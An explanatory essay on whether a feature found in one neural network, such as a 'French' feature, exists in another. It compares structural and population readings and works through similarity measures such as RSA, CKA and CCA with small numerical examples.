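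However, Shea also gives up the idea that distances define content. He discusses Francisco Calvo Garzón's 2003 objection that two networks might represent the same things but arrange them differently, so the distance test would wrongly show a difference. Shea's account allows this, because the content of a cluster does not include its relations to other clusters. He considers matching distances sufficient but not necessary for sameness of content, and sufficient only when the networks give the same outputs for the same samples. A match is therefore good evidence that a feature claim carries over to B, but a mismatch is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

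### Second-order isomorphism and coordinate-free structure

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman introduced the term second-order isomorphism for a match between two patterns of relations. A mental representation of a square does not have to be square, as long as similar shapes have similar representations. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active in a certain location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, so their joint activity mirrors how near the locations are to each other, even if the cells themselves are not next to each other. Laakso and Cottrell applied the same idea to two networks instead of a mind and the world.

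Such a match requires deciding which relations must be preserved. The blog post *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* explores an extreme answer. It proposes that an interpretation of a network should not depend on the coordinates used to describe a layer, and it allows any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, including ones that bend the space. These changes do not preserve distances or straight directions, but the post identifies two kinds of structure that they do preserve.

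The first is a bottleneck. Suppose a layer turns 512 numbers into another 512, but its output depends only on a 22-number summary of the input. No reversible change of coordinates can remove this bottleneck. The second is topology, the way the set of inputs with a given output is connected, for instance whether it forms a line or a closed loop. A discrete example in the post shows why two functions with the same bottleneck can still differ in structure. Take two functions on the numbers 1 to 5, each with two possible outputs. One splits the numbers three and two between the outputs, and the other splits them four and one. Both have a two-value bottleneck, but no relabelling of the numbers turns one function into the other.

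The post estimates that bottlenecks would cover a bit less than half of interpretability, and topology a small further part. The structural reading loses sparsity, the property that few features are active at once, because if any change of coordinates is allowed, one can always choose coordinates in which a layer looks sparse. It also loses the idea of a direction that represents French, because bent coordinates have no privileged straight lines. It therefore needs a narrower set of permitted changes, which the post suggests looking for in the data, the random starting weights or the training process.

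### Interpretability defined by symmetries

A symmetry is a change that leaves some property of interest the same. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that existing definitions of interpretability are too vague to test, and propose four conditions to replace them.

- Inference equivariance: a user can correctly predict the model's outputs.
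- Information invariance: the model keeps the information that its task requires and discards the rest.
- Concept-closure invariance: the model's variables have the same meaning as the user's concepts.
- Structural invariance: the model has a form that the user can reason about. If the user can only follow linear rules, the model must be linear.

Under the first condition, translating the model's output into the user's terms must give the same result as translating the input and letting the user predict the output. The third condition specifies which translations are acceptable. A concept pairs a set of descriptions with the set of objects they fit, so "black" and "noir" express the same concept if they fit the same objects.

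*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a longer treatment of this proposal, defines a concept's meaning by the changes that increase it. If enlarging the picture of an apple raises a user's score for "size", it must also raise the model's score. The amounts need not match, because units are a matter of convention. A French feature would meet this test if its activity rose whenever translating more of an English passage into French would make a reader call the passage more French.

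This definition partly supports the structural reading, because two networks with different weights can both meet it. But it compares each network with a user rather than with another network. It also doesn't require the rest of the activation space to match, so two networks could both match a user's concept of French but differ from each other on nearly everything else. *The Standard Interpretable Model* allows the user to be another AI, in which case the test would compare two networks directly, one concept at a time.

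### The relational reading of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known modern claim about shared structure in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that vision and language models measure the distances between inputs in increasingly similar ways as the models grow. They hypothesise that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality.

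Ramidi and Scharp summarise the formal argument behind this. Imagine that the world is a series of events, and that texts and images each record these events in a one-to-one way. For two events a and b, the pointwise mutual information is

PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ),

which is positive if a and b occur together more often than chance would predict. Under these assumptions, the table of PMI values is the same for texts as for images. Certain training methods push the inner product of two activation vectors (a measure of how far they point the same way) towards the PMI of the events they stand for. With unlimited data and capacity, a text network and an image network would then have the same inner products, and their activation spaces would differ only by a rotation or reflection.

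*Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the evidence of convergence and this way of measuring it, but rejects the reference to Plato. The argument compares representations only by their similarities to one another, and the networks converge on a statistic about which things occur together in the data, so the argument doesn't require an ideal object. The paper instead draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, interpreting categories as useful groupings held together by overlapping resemblances. Images and words go together, on this view, because of what people do with both. Since people's practices change, the shared structure reflects the practices of a particular time. "The same structure as A" would then describe networks trained on the products of roughly the same human practices, and a network trained on the texts of another century might not qualify.

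Ramidi and Scharp also separate the claim that a common structure exists from the claims that it is growing, accurate, becoming more accurate, or representative of the fundamental nature of reality. They defend only the first claim and argue against the last. "Dragon" has almost the same place in English and Portuguese embeddings, near the words for serpents and monsters, even though dragons don't exist. The structural reading also requires only that a common structure exists.

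How much support this view has depends on how strictly one defines "same structure". *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that relational structure converges as models grow, but the trend weakens when the comparison requires closer agreement in the distances themselves.

### Four concepts at the corners of a square

Even a perfect match in distances may not determine which point represents which concept. Stretching the topic axis of the small network by a factor of two puts its four sentences at the corners of a square with sides of length 4. The corners represent four concepts: French text about cats (FC), French text about the weather (FW), English text about the weather (EW) and English text about cats (EC).

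There are 24 ways to assign four labels to the corners of a square. Eight of them keep the distance between every pair of labels the same, because four rotations (counting the one that does nothing) and four reflections leave a square unchanged.

| Corner (4, 2) | Corner (4, 6) | Corner (0, 6) | Corner (0, 2) | What the first axis separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | FW | EW | EC | French from English |
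| FW | FC | EC | EW | French from English |
| EW | EC | FC | FW | English from French |
| EC | EW | FW | FC | English from French |
| FW | EW | EC | FC | Weather from cats |
| EW | FW | FC | EC | Weather from cats |
| EC | FC | FW | EW | Cats from weather |
| FC | EC | EW | FW | Cats from weather |

The first row is correct. In the next three, the axis still concerns language, but two of them swap French and English. In the last four, the direction we called French is a topic direction. Someone who knew all the distances in this network, but nothing else about it, could not tell whether it had a feature for French or a feature for weather.

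Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the measurements behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis can show that two networks organise inputs in similar ways, but provide no criterion for what a given internal state represents.

### Newman's objection

A deeper version of the problem dates from 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman replied to Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that we can learn only the structure of the physical world from science, meaning how things are related and not what the things or relations are in themselves. Newman replied that this would leave us knowing almost nothing, because the claim that *some* relation with a certain structure exists is true of any collection with enough members.

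Four coins on a table can show this. If we number them and call two coins "linked" when they appear together in the list 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–1, the links connect the coins as a square's sides connect its corners, whatever the coins are and wherever they lie. Saying that some relation gives the coins this structure therefore tells us only that there are four of them. Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) apply the objection to language models in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*. Whatever pattern of nearest neighbours a model's words form, some relation among things in the world has the same pattern.

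Li and colleagues answer that the objection fails once we restrict which relations may count, a remedy Newman himself proposed. Laakso and Cottrell met this requirement by choosing straight-line distance in advance. Their correlations could have been low, and were for the real and sequential encodings, so a high correlation between two networks is a substantial finding. The objection still applies if researchers can choose the relation after seeing the data, or if they ignore so many differences that almost any two networks match. The choice of relation also needs a justification from outside the structure, and the stretched network shows that straight-line distance is not an obvious choice.

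### Replies to the content objection

Defenders of the structural reading have several ways to add what bare structure lacks.

One way to choose among the assignments in the table is to use shared inputs as labels. Laakso and Cottrell already did this by labelling each activation with the colour sample that caused it. If a researcher gives "Le chat dort" to both A and B, the two resulting points must correspond, which leaves two of the eight assignments. Doing the same with "Il pleut" leaves only the correct one. But relations among activations then no longer determine content by themselves. Churchland accepted this in 1998. According to Shea, he made content depend on both a point's position among other points and its causal relations to the environment. Fodor and Lepore then asked why the positions were still needed. If a causal link to red things can give the redness dimension its content,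 a causal link to dogs should be able to do the same for the concept of a dog.

Labels also leave some ambiguity. Landau and Keren describe Fodor's disjunction problem, in which a state that usually responds to dogs also responds to a horse in bad light. Its causes alone do not settle whether it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and is always right. Similarly, labeling a point with French sentences may not settle whether it stands for French or for accented letters. And two networks that take different kinds of input, such as text and images, share no inputs until somebody pairs the texts with images.

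Another reply is that real structures are much less symmetric than a square, and a single extra concept can be enough to break the square's symmetry. Suppose French text about dogs lies at (4, 3), on the side between French text about cats and French text about the weather. Its distances to the four corners are 1, 3, 4.12 and 5. Since these are all different, only the correct assignment of the five labels preserves every distance. A language model has many thousands of concepts, so an exact symmetry among them would be very unlikely.

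There is evidence that asymmetry helps in practice. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation by Aho and colleagues of how children learn words. The program started with a small set of words already matched to images. It then had to match two new words to two new images, using only their similarities to the known ones. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83. Some methods need no known pairs. But even without exact symmetry, when two networks match only approximately, a wrong assignment that nearly preserves the distances can fit as well as the right one.

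On this reply, the structural reading depends on a fact about the world, that the concepts in question happen to form an irregular pattern. It also depends on someone knowing what one of the two structures is about. Ramidi and Scharp discuss a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns the patterns of English messages without ever seeing what they describe. They suggest the octopus could find out what the words refer to by matching its space of words to a space of camera images, but this works only if it knows what the images show. A unique match passes content from one system to another, but the first system must have got its content in some other way.

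The reply with the most support among philosophers is that only relations the network uses should count. According to Williams, structural correspondences are too common for every one to be a representation. The system must use the correspondence, so that its success at some task depends on how closely the two structures match. Place cells in rats are a good candidate. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain searches through the network of place cells for a short path, and it would choose badly if cells that are active together did not correspond to nearby places.

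Williams uses this condition to question claims about language models. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that prompts about similar colours produce somewhat similar activations in several models. This match may be a coincidence, or the activations may mirror how people use colour words, which in turn mirrors the colours. In the second case, the model's success may depend only on the words. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, likewise hold that comparing tables of similarities cannot by itself show how a system uses those similarities. They also think a representational mechanism must be able to evaluate its information, for example by checking whether several sources agree.

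The condition solves the problem of the stretched network. The stretched network's straight-line distances differ from the original's, but its readout weights compensate, so a change of topic has the same effect on the output in both networks. If we count only the relations that affect the output, the two networks have the same structure.

Some versions of this reply count a system's history as part of its use. Landau and Keren discuss theories on which a state represents whatever evolution or learning gave it the function of indicating. On these theories, Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person created accidentally by lightning, would at first have no such functions. A similar case for networks is a file of random numbers that happens to match A's weights. No experiment could distinguish it from A, yet it has a French feature on the structural reading and lacks one on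 the strictest historical theories. Landau and Keren favour a less strict theory, on which such a system could acquire contents by learning and interacting with its surroundings.

The structural reading was attractive mainly because a claim about A could be extended to B once someone had shown that the two share a geometry. The appeal to use weakens this advantage, even without an appeal to history. Fodor and Lepore imagine a group of neurons whose activity makes an animal flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, become part of a larger brain, the same pattern of activity may no longer make the animal flee or have any other effect. A researcher who finds A's geometry in B therefore has a good idea of where to look for the French feature, but still has to intervene on B to find out whether B uses it.

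## The view that a feature claim is about a population of trained networks

A biologist who dissects a dozen frogs and writes that the frog's heart has three chambers is making a claim about frogs in general. On the population reading, feature claims work the same way. Network A is a specimen, and "A has a feature for French text" means that networks of A's kind tend to have such a feature. Networks are of the same kind if they share an architecture, training data and an objective, such as predicting the next word. Trott argues that interpretability research mostly aims at general claims like this, although in practice it examines particular networks.

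### The universality hypothesis

The best-known version of this idea is the universality hypothesis in *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020), an essay about networks that classify photographs. The hypothesis is that similar features and circuits (groups of features and the weights that connect them) form in different models and on different tasks. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors, and detectors for borders between fine and coarse detail, in four architectures. They had also seen a couple of these simple features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

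They called this evidence anecdotal. Two neurons in different networks can be highly correlated and still represent different features. For example, one might detect fur and the other dogs' bodies. A proper test would identify several features in many models and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. *An Ontology of Representations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that researchers tend to notice the features that look alike and set aside the messy ones. It also argues that edge and curve detectors are close to the best possible way to encode small patches of an image, so their recurrence is weak evidence that features for dogs or trees also recur.

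Olah and colleagues explained why universality matters by imagining a world in which every species had its own organelles and proteins, where biologists might study only a few important species. Similarly, if universality is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year". If it holds in its strongest sense, they could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for every new network. The essay also allows for cases in between, where only some lessons transfer.

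Bereska and Gavves later separated a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong form, the same core features and circuits arise in all networks trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques. In the weak form, networks converge on solutions that follow the same principles, but the features and circuits can vary with seed, architecture and training settings. The strong form predicts a French feature in every network like A, while the weak form predicts only that each will have some way of handling French.

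In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) relied on weak universality to test claims about one network by studying another. Anthropic had claimed that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and that turning these features up or down steers what the model writes. Claude's weights are not public, so they used the public model Llama 3.1 8B and assumed that their results would be indicative of Anthropic's. They reproduced the basic effects, but steering was fragile and depended on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context.

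Ronge and colleagues describe weak universality as the idea that models converge on the best solution for their task, data and architecture, and therefore learn similar features. This is a stronger claim than Bereska and Gavves's version, which allows the features to vary. Llama and Claude also come from different companies and have different training data. The results are good evidence that the method can be unreliable on a large language model, but weaker evidence that it is equally unreliable on Claude.

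### How much a sample can show

A claim about a population of networks must specify which population, because network A belongs to many. These include the networks with exactly the same architecture and training data, the transformers trained on English text, and all the language models anyone could train. A claim about a wider population is more useful, but A is weaker evidence for it.

A small sample can leave a feature's frequency very uncertain. Suppose a fraction p of the class has a French feature, and a researcher picks k networks at random and finds the feature in all of them. The probability of this result is pᵏ. If we reject values of p that make the result less than 5% likely, the lowest remaining value is 0.05^(1/k). For one network this is 5%, so almost any frequency is still possible. For nine networks it is about 72%, so more than a quarter of the class could still lack the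 feature. To raise this limit to 95%, a researcher would need to find the feature in all of 59 networks.

The calculation also assumes random sampling. A laboratory can choose seeds at random, but nobody can randomly sample language models in general. Trott points out that companies and research groups build models for their own purposes, so the available models do not represent the possible ones. Psychology has a similar problem because it has long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Trott replies that a question can be important even if it is hard to investigate, and that researchers can start with public collections such as Pythia and OLMo 2. This reply is a good reason to do the research, but it does not justify the generalisations people already make from one model.

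Scientists sometimes generalise safely from a single specimen. A chemist who measures the melting point of one piece of pure copper doesn't need to test others, because there are good reasons to think that all pure copper melts at the same temperature. To generalise from one network, defenders of the population reading need a similar reason to think that trained networks are alike.

### Five ways for mechanisms to correspond

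They also need to say how the networks are alike. Neurophysiologists classify cells by their gene expression, function, timing and connections, even though circuits vary between individual animals. Trott proposes five similar ways a mechanism in one network can correspond to one in another. His examples concern attention heads, but he says the scheme could apply to any component, so it can be adapted to a French feature.

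| Correspondence | What it would mean for French features in A and B |
|---|---|
| Function | Both do the same job, such as marking a text as French |
| Position | Both are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Development | Both appear after a similar amount of training |
| Relations | Both connect to the same other components, such as detectors for French word endings |
| Configuration | Both occupy a matching region of weight space or activation space |

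The last row comes closest to the structural reading. Trott thinks only function is strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. He responds to the objection that function is therefore enough by arguing that the other four can make us more confident that the mechanisms are the same. Differences are also informative, for instance if a circuit appears later in smaller networks.

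Trott's best candidates for general mechanisms are induction heads, a type of attention head. Attention heads move information between tokens (words or word fragments) in a transformer. For each token, a head copies information from that token and earlier ones, in proportions that add up to one. When a token has occurred before, an induction head finds what followed it last time and raises the probability that the same thing will follow again. Researchers have found induction heads in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths and at similar times in training. They are also consistently paired with another head, which copies information from the previous token.

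Trott suggests two reasons for their success. Their function is defined in terms of sequences of tokens, which a language model works with directly, rather than a category that people brought to the analysis. That function also directly helps the model predict the next token. A French feature would meet the second condition, since knowing the language narrows down the next word considerably, but not the first, since French is a human category.

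### Heads that look one token back

Trott tested two of the five correspondences on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. He examined the Pythia networks mentioned earlier, 36 in all and with 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in their training. Each network read sentences from ten English stories. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score was

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

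where A(i, j) is the weight that the head gives to token j when processing token i. A head with a score of 1 would look only at the previous token.

In every network, the highest score of any head rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve that used only the training step as input fitted the highest scores of all the networks with an R² of 0.95, so seed and size together explain at most 5% of the variation. The curves of networks of the same size but different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for networks of different sizes. In larger networks, the rise began slightly earlier, was steeper and went higher. It may have gone higher partly because larger networks have more heads from which to take the maximum.

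The heads were much less consistent in their position. In the smallest models they tended to form in the third or fourth layer, depending on the seed, and there was little agreement between sizes beyond a slight preference for the middle layers. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there was no reason to expect it to match across models.

This is good evidence that training can produce a mechanism on a predictable schedule. But there were few checkpoints after step 1,000, so differences of several hundred steps in that range would not have shown up. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether the networks use what the heads copy. He accepts that the heads are simple and the class of networks narrow, but says he chose an easy case on purpose, because generalisation should work there if it works anywhere. The experiment provides little evidence about harder cases,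 such as a French feature.

Two other objections concern whether anyone needs such a theory. The first is that interpretability researchers study individual networks and have no need to generalise. Trott answers that the field's stated ambitions suggest otherwise, and that the work would be far more manageable if findings from one network applied to others. The second is that automated tools will soon analyse each new network from scratch. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of how networks resemble each other to make sense of the results. That is true of scientists, but an auditor examining one hospital's model would be satisfied with the automated analysis.

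### Same geometry, different origin

The population and structural readings can have different implications for the same network. Suppose an engineer writes a program that takes a table of the distances between A's activations and calculates, without any training, weights for a new network, C, that reproduces them. On the structural reading, C has a French feature if A does, but on the population reading, C is outside the class that the claim is about, so findings about C are not evidence about that class. If A's architecture were trained from a new seed and ended up with an unusual geometry and no French feature, the resulting network would be an exception to the population claim but not to the structural one.

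If C and A work in the same way, their histories probably don't matter to a claim about C's internal workings, as a defender of the structural reading might point out. History does matter for prediction, because someone who knows that a training process usually produces a French feature can expect one in the next network it trains before anyone has examined that network.

### Features as natural kinds

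The comparison with copper suggests another way to state the population reading, because copper is a natural kind. In *Is Semantics Possible?*, Putnam (1970) describes natural kinds as classes of explanatory importance whose usual characteristics are "held together" by deep-lying mechanisms. He and Saul Kripke argued that a word for such a kind gets its meaning from samples people point to, not from a list of properties. The word then refers to whatever shares the samples' underlying nature, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is.

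*Meaning and Reference* (Putnam, 1973) describes Twin Earth, a planet whose seas contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first call it water, but after analysing it they would say they had been wrong.

If this theory applies to networks, researchers who point to a direction in A and call it a French feature are referring to whatever shares its nature in other networks. A direction in B that is active on all the same test sentences but responds only to accented letters would not be a French feature, just as XYZ is not water. The theory would also explain how researchers who define "feature" differently can still be talking about the same things. According to the encyclopedia article *Natural Kinds*, the theory allows "electron" to keep its reference while physicists' beliefs about electrons change completely.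 Ayonrinde and Jaburi also compare features to subatomic particles, describing them as unseen entities that researchers must posit and discover.

Philosophers do not seem to have applied the account to the word "feature". The nearest attempt is *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which uses Kripke's theory to explain what the states and outputs of AI systems refer to. It holds that a symbol's role in a network's calculations does not determine what the symbol refers to. The name "Paris" refers to the city because a chain of speakers leads back to an occasion when someone gave the city that name. If the same is true of a network's internal states, copying the geometry would not be enough to make one of C's directions stand for French.

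The account is incomplete for features. Putnam notes that pointing to a glass and saying "this liquid is called water" assumes a relation of being the same liquid, which chemistry eventually explained. For features, researchers have not agreed on the relation, which could be any of Trott's five correspondences or some combination of them. *Externalism without Essentialism* explains that Kripke also required most of the original samples to belong to a single kind. Jade turned out to be two different minerals. If the latents that researchers label "French" are a mixture of several mechanisms, "French feature" might likewise refer to more than one kind.

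Ian Hacking argues that Kripke and Putnam held very different theories. According to *Externalism without Essentialism*, one difference is that Kripke, unlike Putnam, believed kinds are exclusive divisions in nature that we discover. The population reading needs only Putnam's weaker requirement that a kind be important for explanation.

It is also unclear whether the theory extends to things like networks. Some philosophers doubt that it works for biological kinds, and Olivero describes a continuing debate about Putnam's proposal to include artefacts such as pencils. Networks are artefacts, but nobody designs their features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that networks "aren't built; they're grown". That makes features more like an animal's organs than like pencils, and organs vary within a species in a way that samples of copper don't.

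### The natural latents theorem

Different networks may share a kind of feature because the data strongly constrain what they learn. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one learner's concepts are guaranteed to be translatable into another's. Their "latents" are hidden variables in a learner's model of the world and are unrelated to the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

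Two learners, Alice and Bob, each build a probabilistic model of data that comes in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the first and second halves of a document. Alice explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable Λᴬ, and Bob with Λᴮ. The theorem uses three conditions.

- Agreement on observables: both models assign the same probability to every possible pair of halves.
- Mediation: once the hidden variable is known, the halves are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). This must hold for both learners.
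- Redundancy: either half alone is enough to work out Alice's variable, so Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

When agreement and mediation hold, Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of whatever variable Bob uses if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent.

Suppose, for example, that the two halves of each document always share a language and a topic but are otherwise independent.

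| Hidden variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Language alone | No, because the halves also share a topic | Yes |
| Language and topic | Yes | Yes |
| The complete first half | Yes | No, because the second half doesn't reveal its details |

The pair of language and topic is the natural latent. Bob's variable must determine this pair because it has to account for everything the two halves have in common, and each half reveals the language and topic. For the other direction, suppose Alice's variable is a function of whatever hidden variable Bob uses. Bob may use either complete half, since the two halves are independent once one of them is known. Each half alone must therefore determine Alice's variable, which is redundancy.

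The first part of this argument does not depend on Alice's variable satisfying mediation, so it works for language alone, although language is not a natural latent here. Any learner whose hidden variable fully explains how the halves of a document are related must have the information about whether the document is French.

The result also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats the procedure with the same coin. Given the bias, the two batches are independent. The majority side in the first batch can nearly always be inferred from the second, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, mostly from coins that are almost fair. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority side with at most twice that uncertainty, about 0.12 bits.

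This is the best reason to expect features to form natural kinds, but it doesn't guarantee that every network has a French feature. A natural latent may not exist for a given set of data. The approximate version of the theorem relaxes mediation and redundancy but still requires exact agreement on predictions, and two trained networks never agree exactly. The theorem also allows the function of Bob's variable to be very complicated. Bob could scramble the information about language across thousands of numbers so that no direction separates French from English, and the theorem would still hold.

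The theorem also doesn't prove that learners will use natural latents, though Wentworth and Lorell suggest they will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so computing it would help a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so it is useful to a system that must not depend too much on any one input. And since the theorem has no conditions on seeds or architectures, it would support claims about a much wider class of systems than networks trained like A, including hand-built systems that make the same predictions.

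*An Ontology of Representations* accepts the theorem but disputes the further claim that important variables in the world are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas, which can be estimated from any small region and, once known, leaves distant regions roughly independent. The post replies that the large-scale description of a gas depends on how physicists group its microscopic states, and that a gas of molecules and a gas of photons both have temperatures but share no microscopic property. It also argues that networks may agree because people made all their training data, with human instruments and for human purposes.

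This last point barely weakens a modest population claim, because a class such as "transformers trained on human text" includes the shared human source in its definition. But it does count against extending the claim to every intelligent system. The details of training may also matter a lot. A commenter on the post reports that the same architecture learned nothing transferable from a text collection small enough to memorise, but formed concepts that also fitted unseen novels when the collection was too large to memorise.

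### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that networks have a fixed set of features, which a periodic table of features would require. His essay *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) starts from the claim that networks represent features as directions. Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weak form of this claim, that it is true of some or many features. The strong form is that it is true of all or nearly all features. Researchers often add that each direction stands for one thing that people can understand on its own. If both were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe a network.

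Smith questions whether the world divides into simple concepts. It is unclear, for example, whether "greyhound" is a separate concept or a variety of "dog". If a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape, a large enough sparse autoencoder could list the nine combinations instead of the six directions, and the longer list would reflect less understanding of the network. Some directions may also have no meaning outside the computation, like a variable that counts how often a program has repeated a step.

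Smith's deeper objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. A chess program may always move its knights correctly without storing a rule about knights, because many small processes together produce the right moves. Smith's clearest case is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it chooses a move after searching 200 moves ahead, there may be no part of the program that represents the reason.

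This helps show what the natural latents theorem leaves open. A network's state can determine whether a text is French even if nothing in the network stands for French. All networks like A could then recognise French, though only some of them might have a French feature. Tacit knowledge seems less likely for a text's language than for chess strategy, because a network needs that information at almost every word and would benefit from storing it once.

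Smith points out that even where the feature exists, it explains less than it seems to. A feature for Arabic could respond only to the alphabet or also to grammar, and these would be very different discoveries. On the natural-kind account, two such features might not belong to the same kind.

In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. He now thinks one objection always ruled out the version with understandable features. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. This is a strong argument against treating features as a complete theory of understanding, but it doesn't show that the directions don't recur across networks. Smith finds it more defensible, though still doubtful, that networks work mainly with directions, many of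 which may have no simple interpretation. The population reading is compatible with that view, because a direction can recur in every network of a class even if no one has a name for it.

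## How methods compare representations, and what each counts as the same

Testing whether network B has the same structure as network A requires comparing their activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys about three dozen measures for doing so. For nearly all of them, a researcher first gives both networks the same n inputs, records one layer of each, and writes the activations as matrices X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit.

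The measures differ in their invariances, the changes to a representation that leave the score unchanged. For example, a measure that is invariant to rotation scores a representation and its rotated copy as identical. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that a measure should be invariant to exactly the changes the researcher considers harmless. The choice of measure therefore defines which representations count as having the same structure.

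### Three networks and three inputs

Three tiny networks show how much this choice matters. Each has a layer of two units and receives a picture of a cat, a dog or a car.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Car | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) | (0, 3) |

B is A rotated by 90 degrees, and C is A with the first axis stretched by four. In A and B, the distance is 1 from cat to dog, 3 from cat to car and about 3.16 from dog to car. In C, these distances are 4, 3 and 5. The cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in A and B, but the car in C.

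Every measure below that ignores rotation gives A and B a perfect score. They disagree about A and C.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where nobody can say which neuron in one brain corresponds to which neuron in another. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, explain how it avoids the problem. For each system, the researcher makes a table of the dissimilarities between every pair of inputs, and then correlates the two tables:

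RSA(X, Y) = corr(d(X), d(Y))

Here d(X) is the list of n(n − 1)/2 dissimilarities in X. Laakso and Cottrell used this measure on their colour networks, with straight-line distances and Pearson correlation.

For A and C, the lists are (1, 3, 3.16) and (4, 3, 5), and their correlation is 0.07. By this measure, the two networks have almost nothing in common. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that researchers often use rank correlation instead, which depends only on the order of the distances. The ranks are (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), and their correlation is 0.5.

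The choice of dissimilarity also determines what RSA ignores. A popular alternative to straight-line distance is one minus the correlation between two activation vectors, computed across units. This calculation subtracts each vector's average over its units, and that average depends on the axes, so a rotation can change the result. An RSA score is therefore incomplete unless it is reported with the dissimilarity and the type of correlation used.

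### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares two tables of similarities, but it uses inner products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. One first centres each matrix by subtracting from every unit its average over the inputs. The linear version is then

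CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Each entry of YᵀX is proportional to the covariance between a unit of one network and a unit of the other, so the numerator adds up the squared covariances of all such pairs. Kornblith and colleagues show that this sum equals the inner product of the two tables of similarities between inputs. One can therefore compute CKA from units or from inputs, without matching any unit to another.

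After centring, A's three vectors are (−1/3, −1), (2/3, −1) and (−1/3, 2), and C's are the same except that the first number in each is multiplied by four. The entries of YᵀX are 8/3, −4, −1 and 6, and their squares add up to 60.1. The two terms in the denominator are 6.20 and 13.48, so the score is 60.1/(6.20 × 13.48), or about 0.72.

RSA with straight-line distances and linear CKA ignore the same changes: rotation, reflection, shifts, and scaling the whole space by one factor. But RSA gives A and C a score of 0.07, while CKA gives them 0.72. Much of CKA's higher score comes from the second axis, which is the same in both networks and contributes 36 of the 60.1 in the numerator. A measure's invariances therefore determine which representations it counts as exactly the same, but not how different it rates the others. A threshold such as "above 0.7" can't be interpreted without knowing which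 measure was used.

### Canonical correlation and the case for ignoring linear maps

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of C's units that are as strongly correlated as possible across the inputs. It then looks for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones:

ρᵢ = max corr(Xwᵢ, Yvᵢ)

The usual score is the average of the ρᵢ. Because the weights can take any values, applying an invertible linear map to either representation doesn't change the score, even if the map stretches some directions more than others. C's first unit is four times A's and their second units are identical, so both correlations are 1 and CCA counts A and C as the same.

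*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) argues that this invariance suits neural networks because a network typically applies a linear map and a shift to a layer's output before using it. The next layer's weights can undo any stretch, as they did in the French example.

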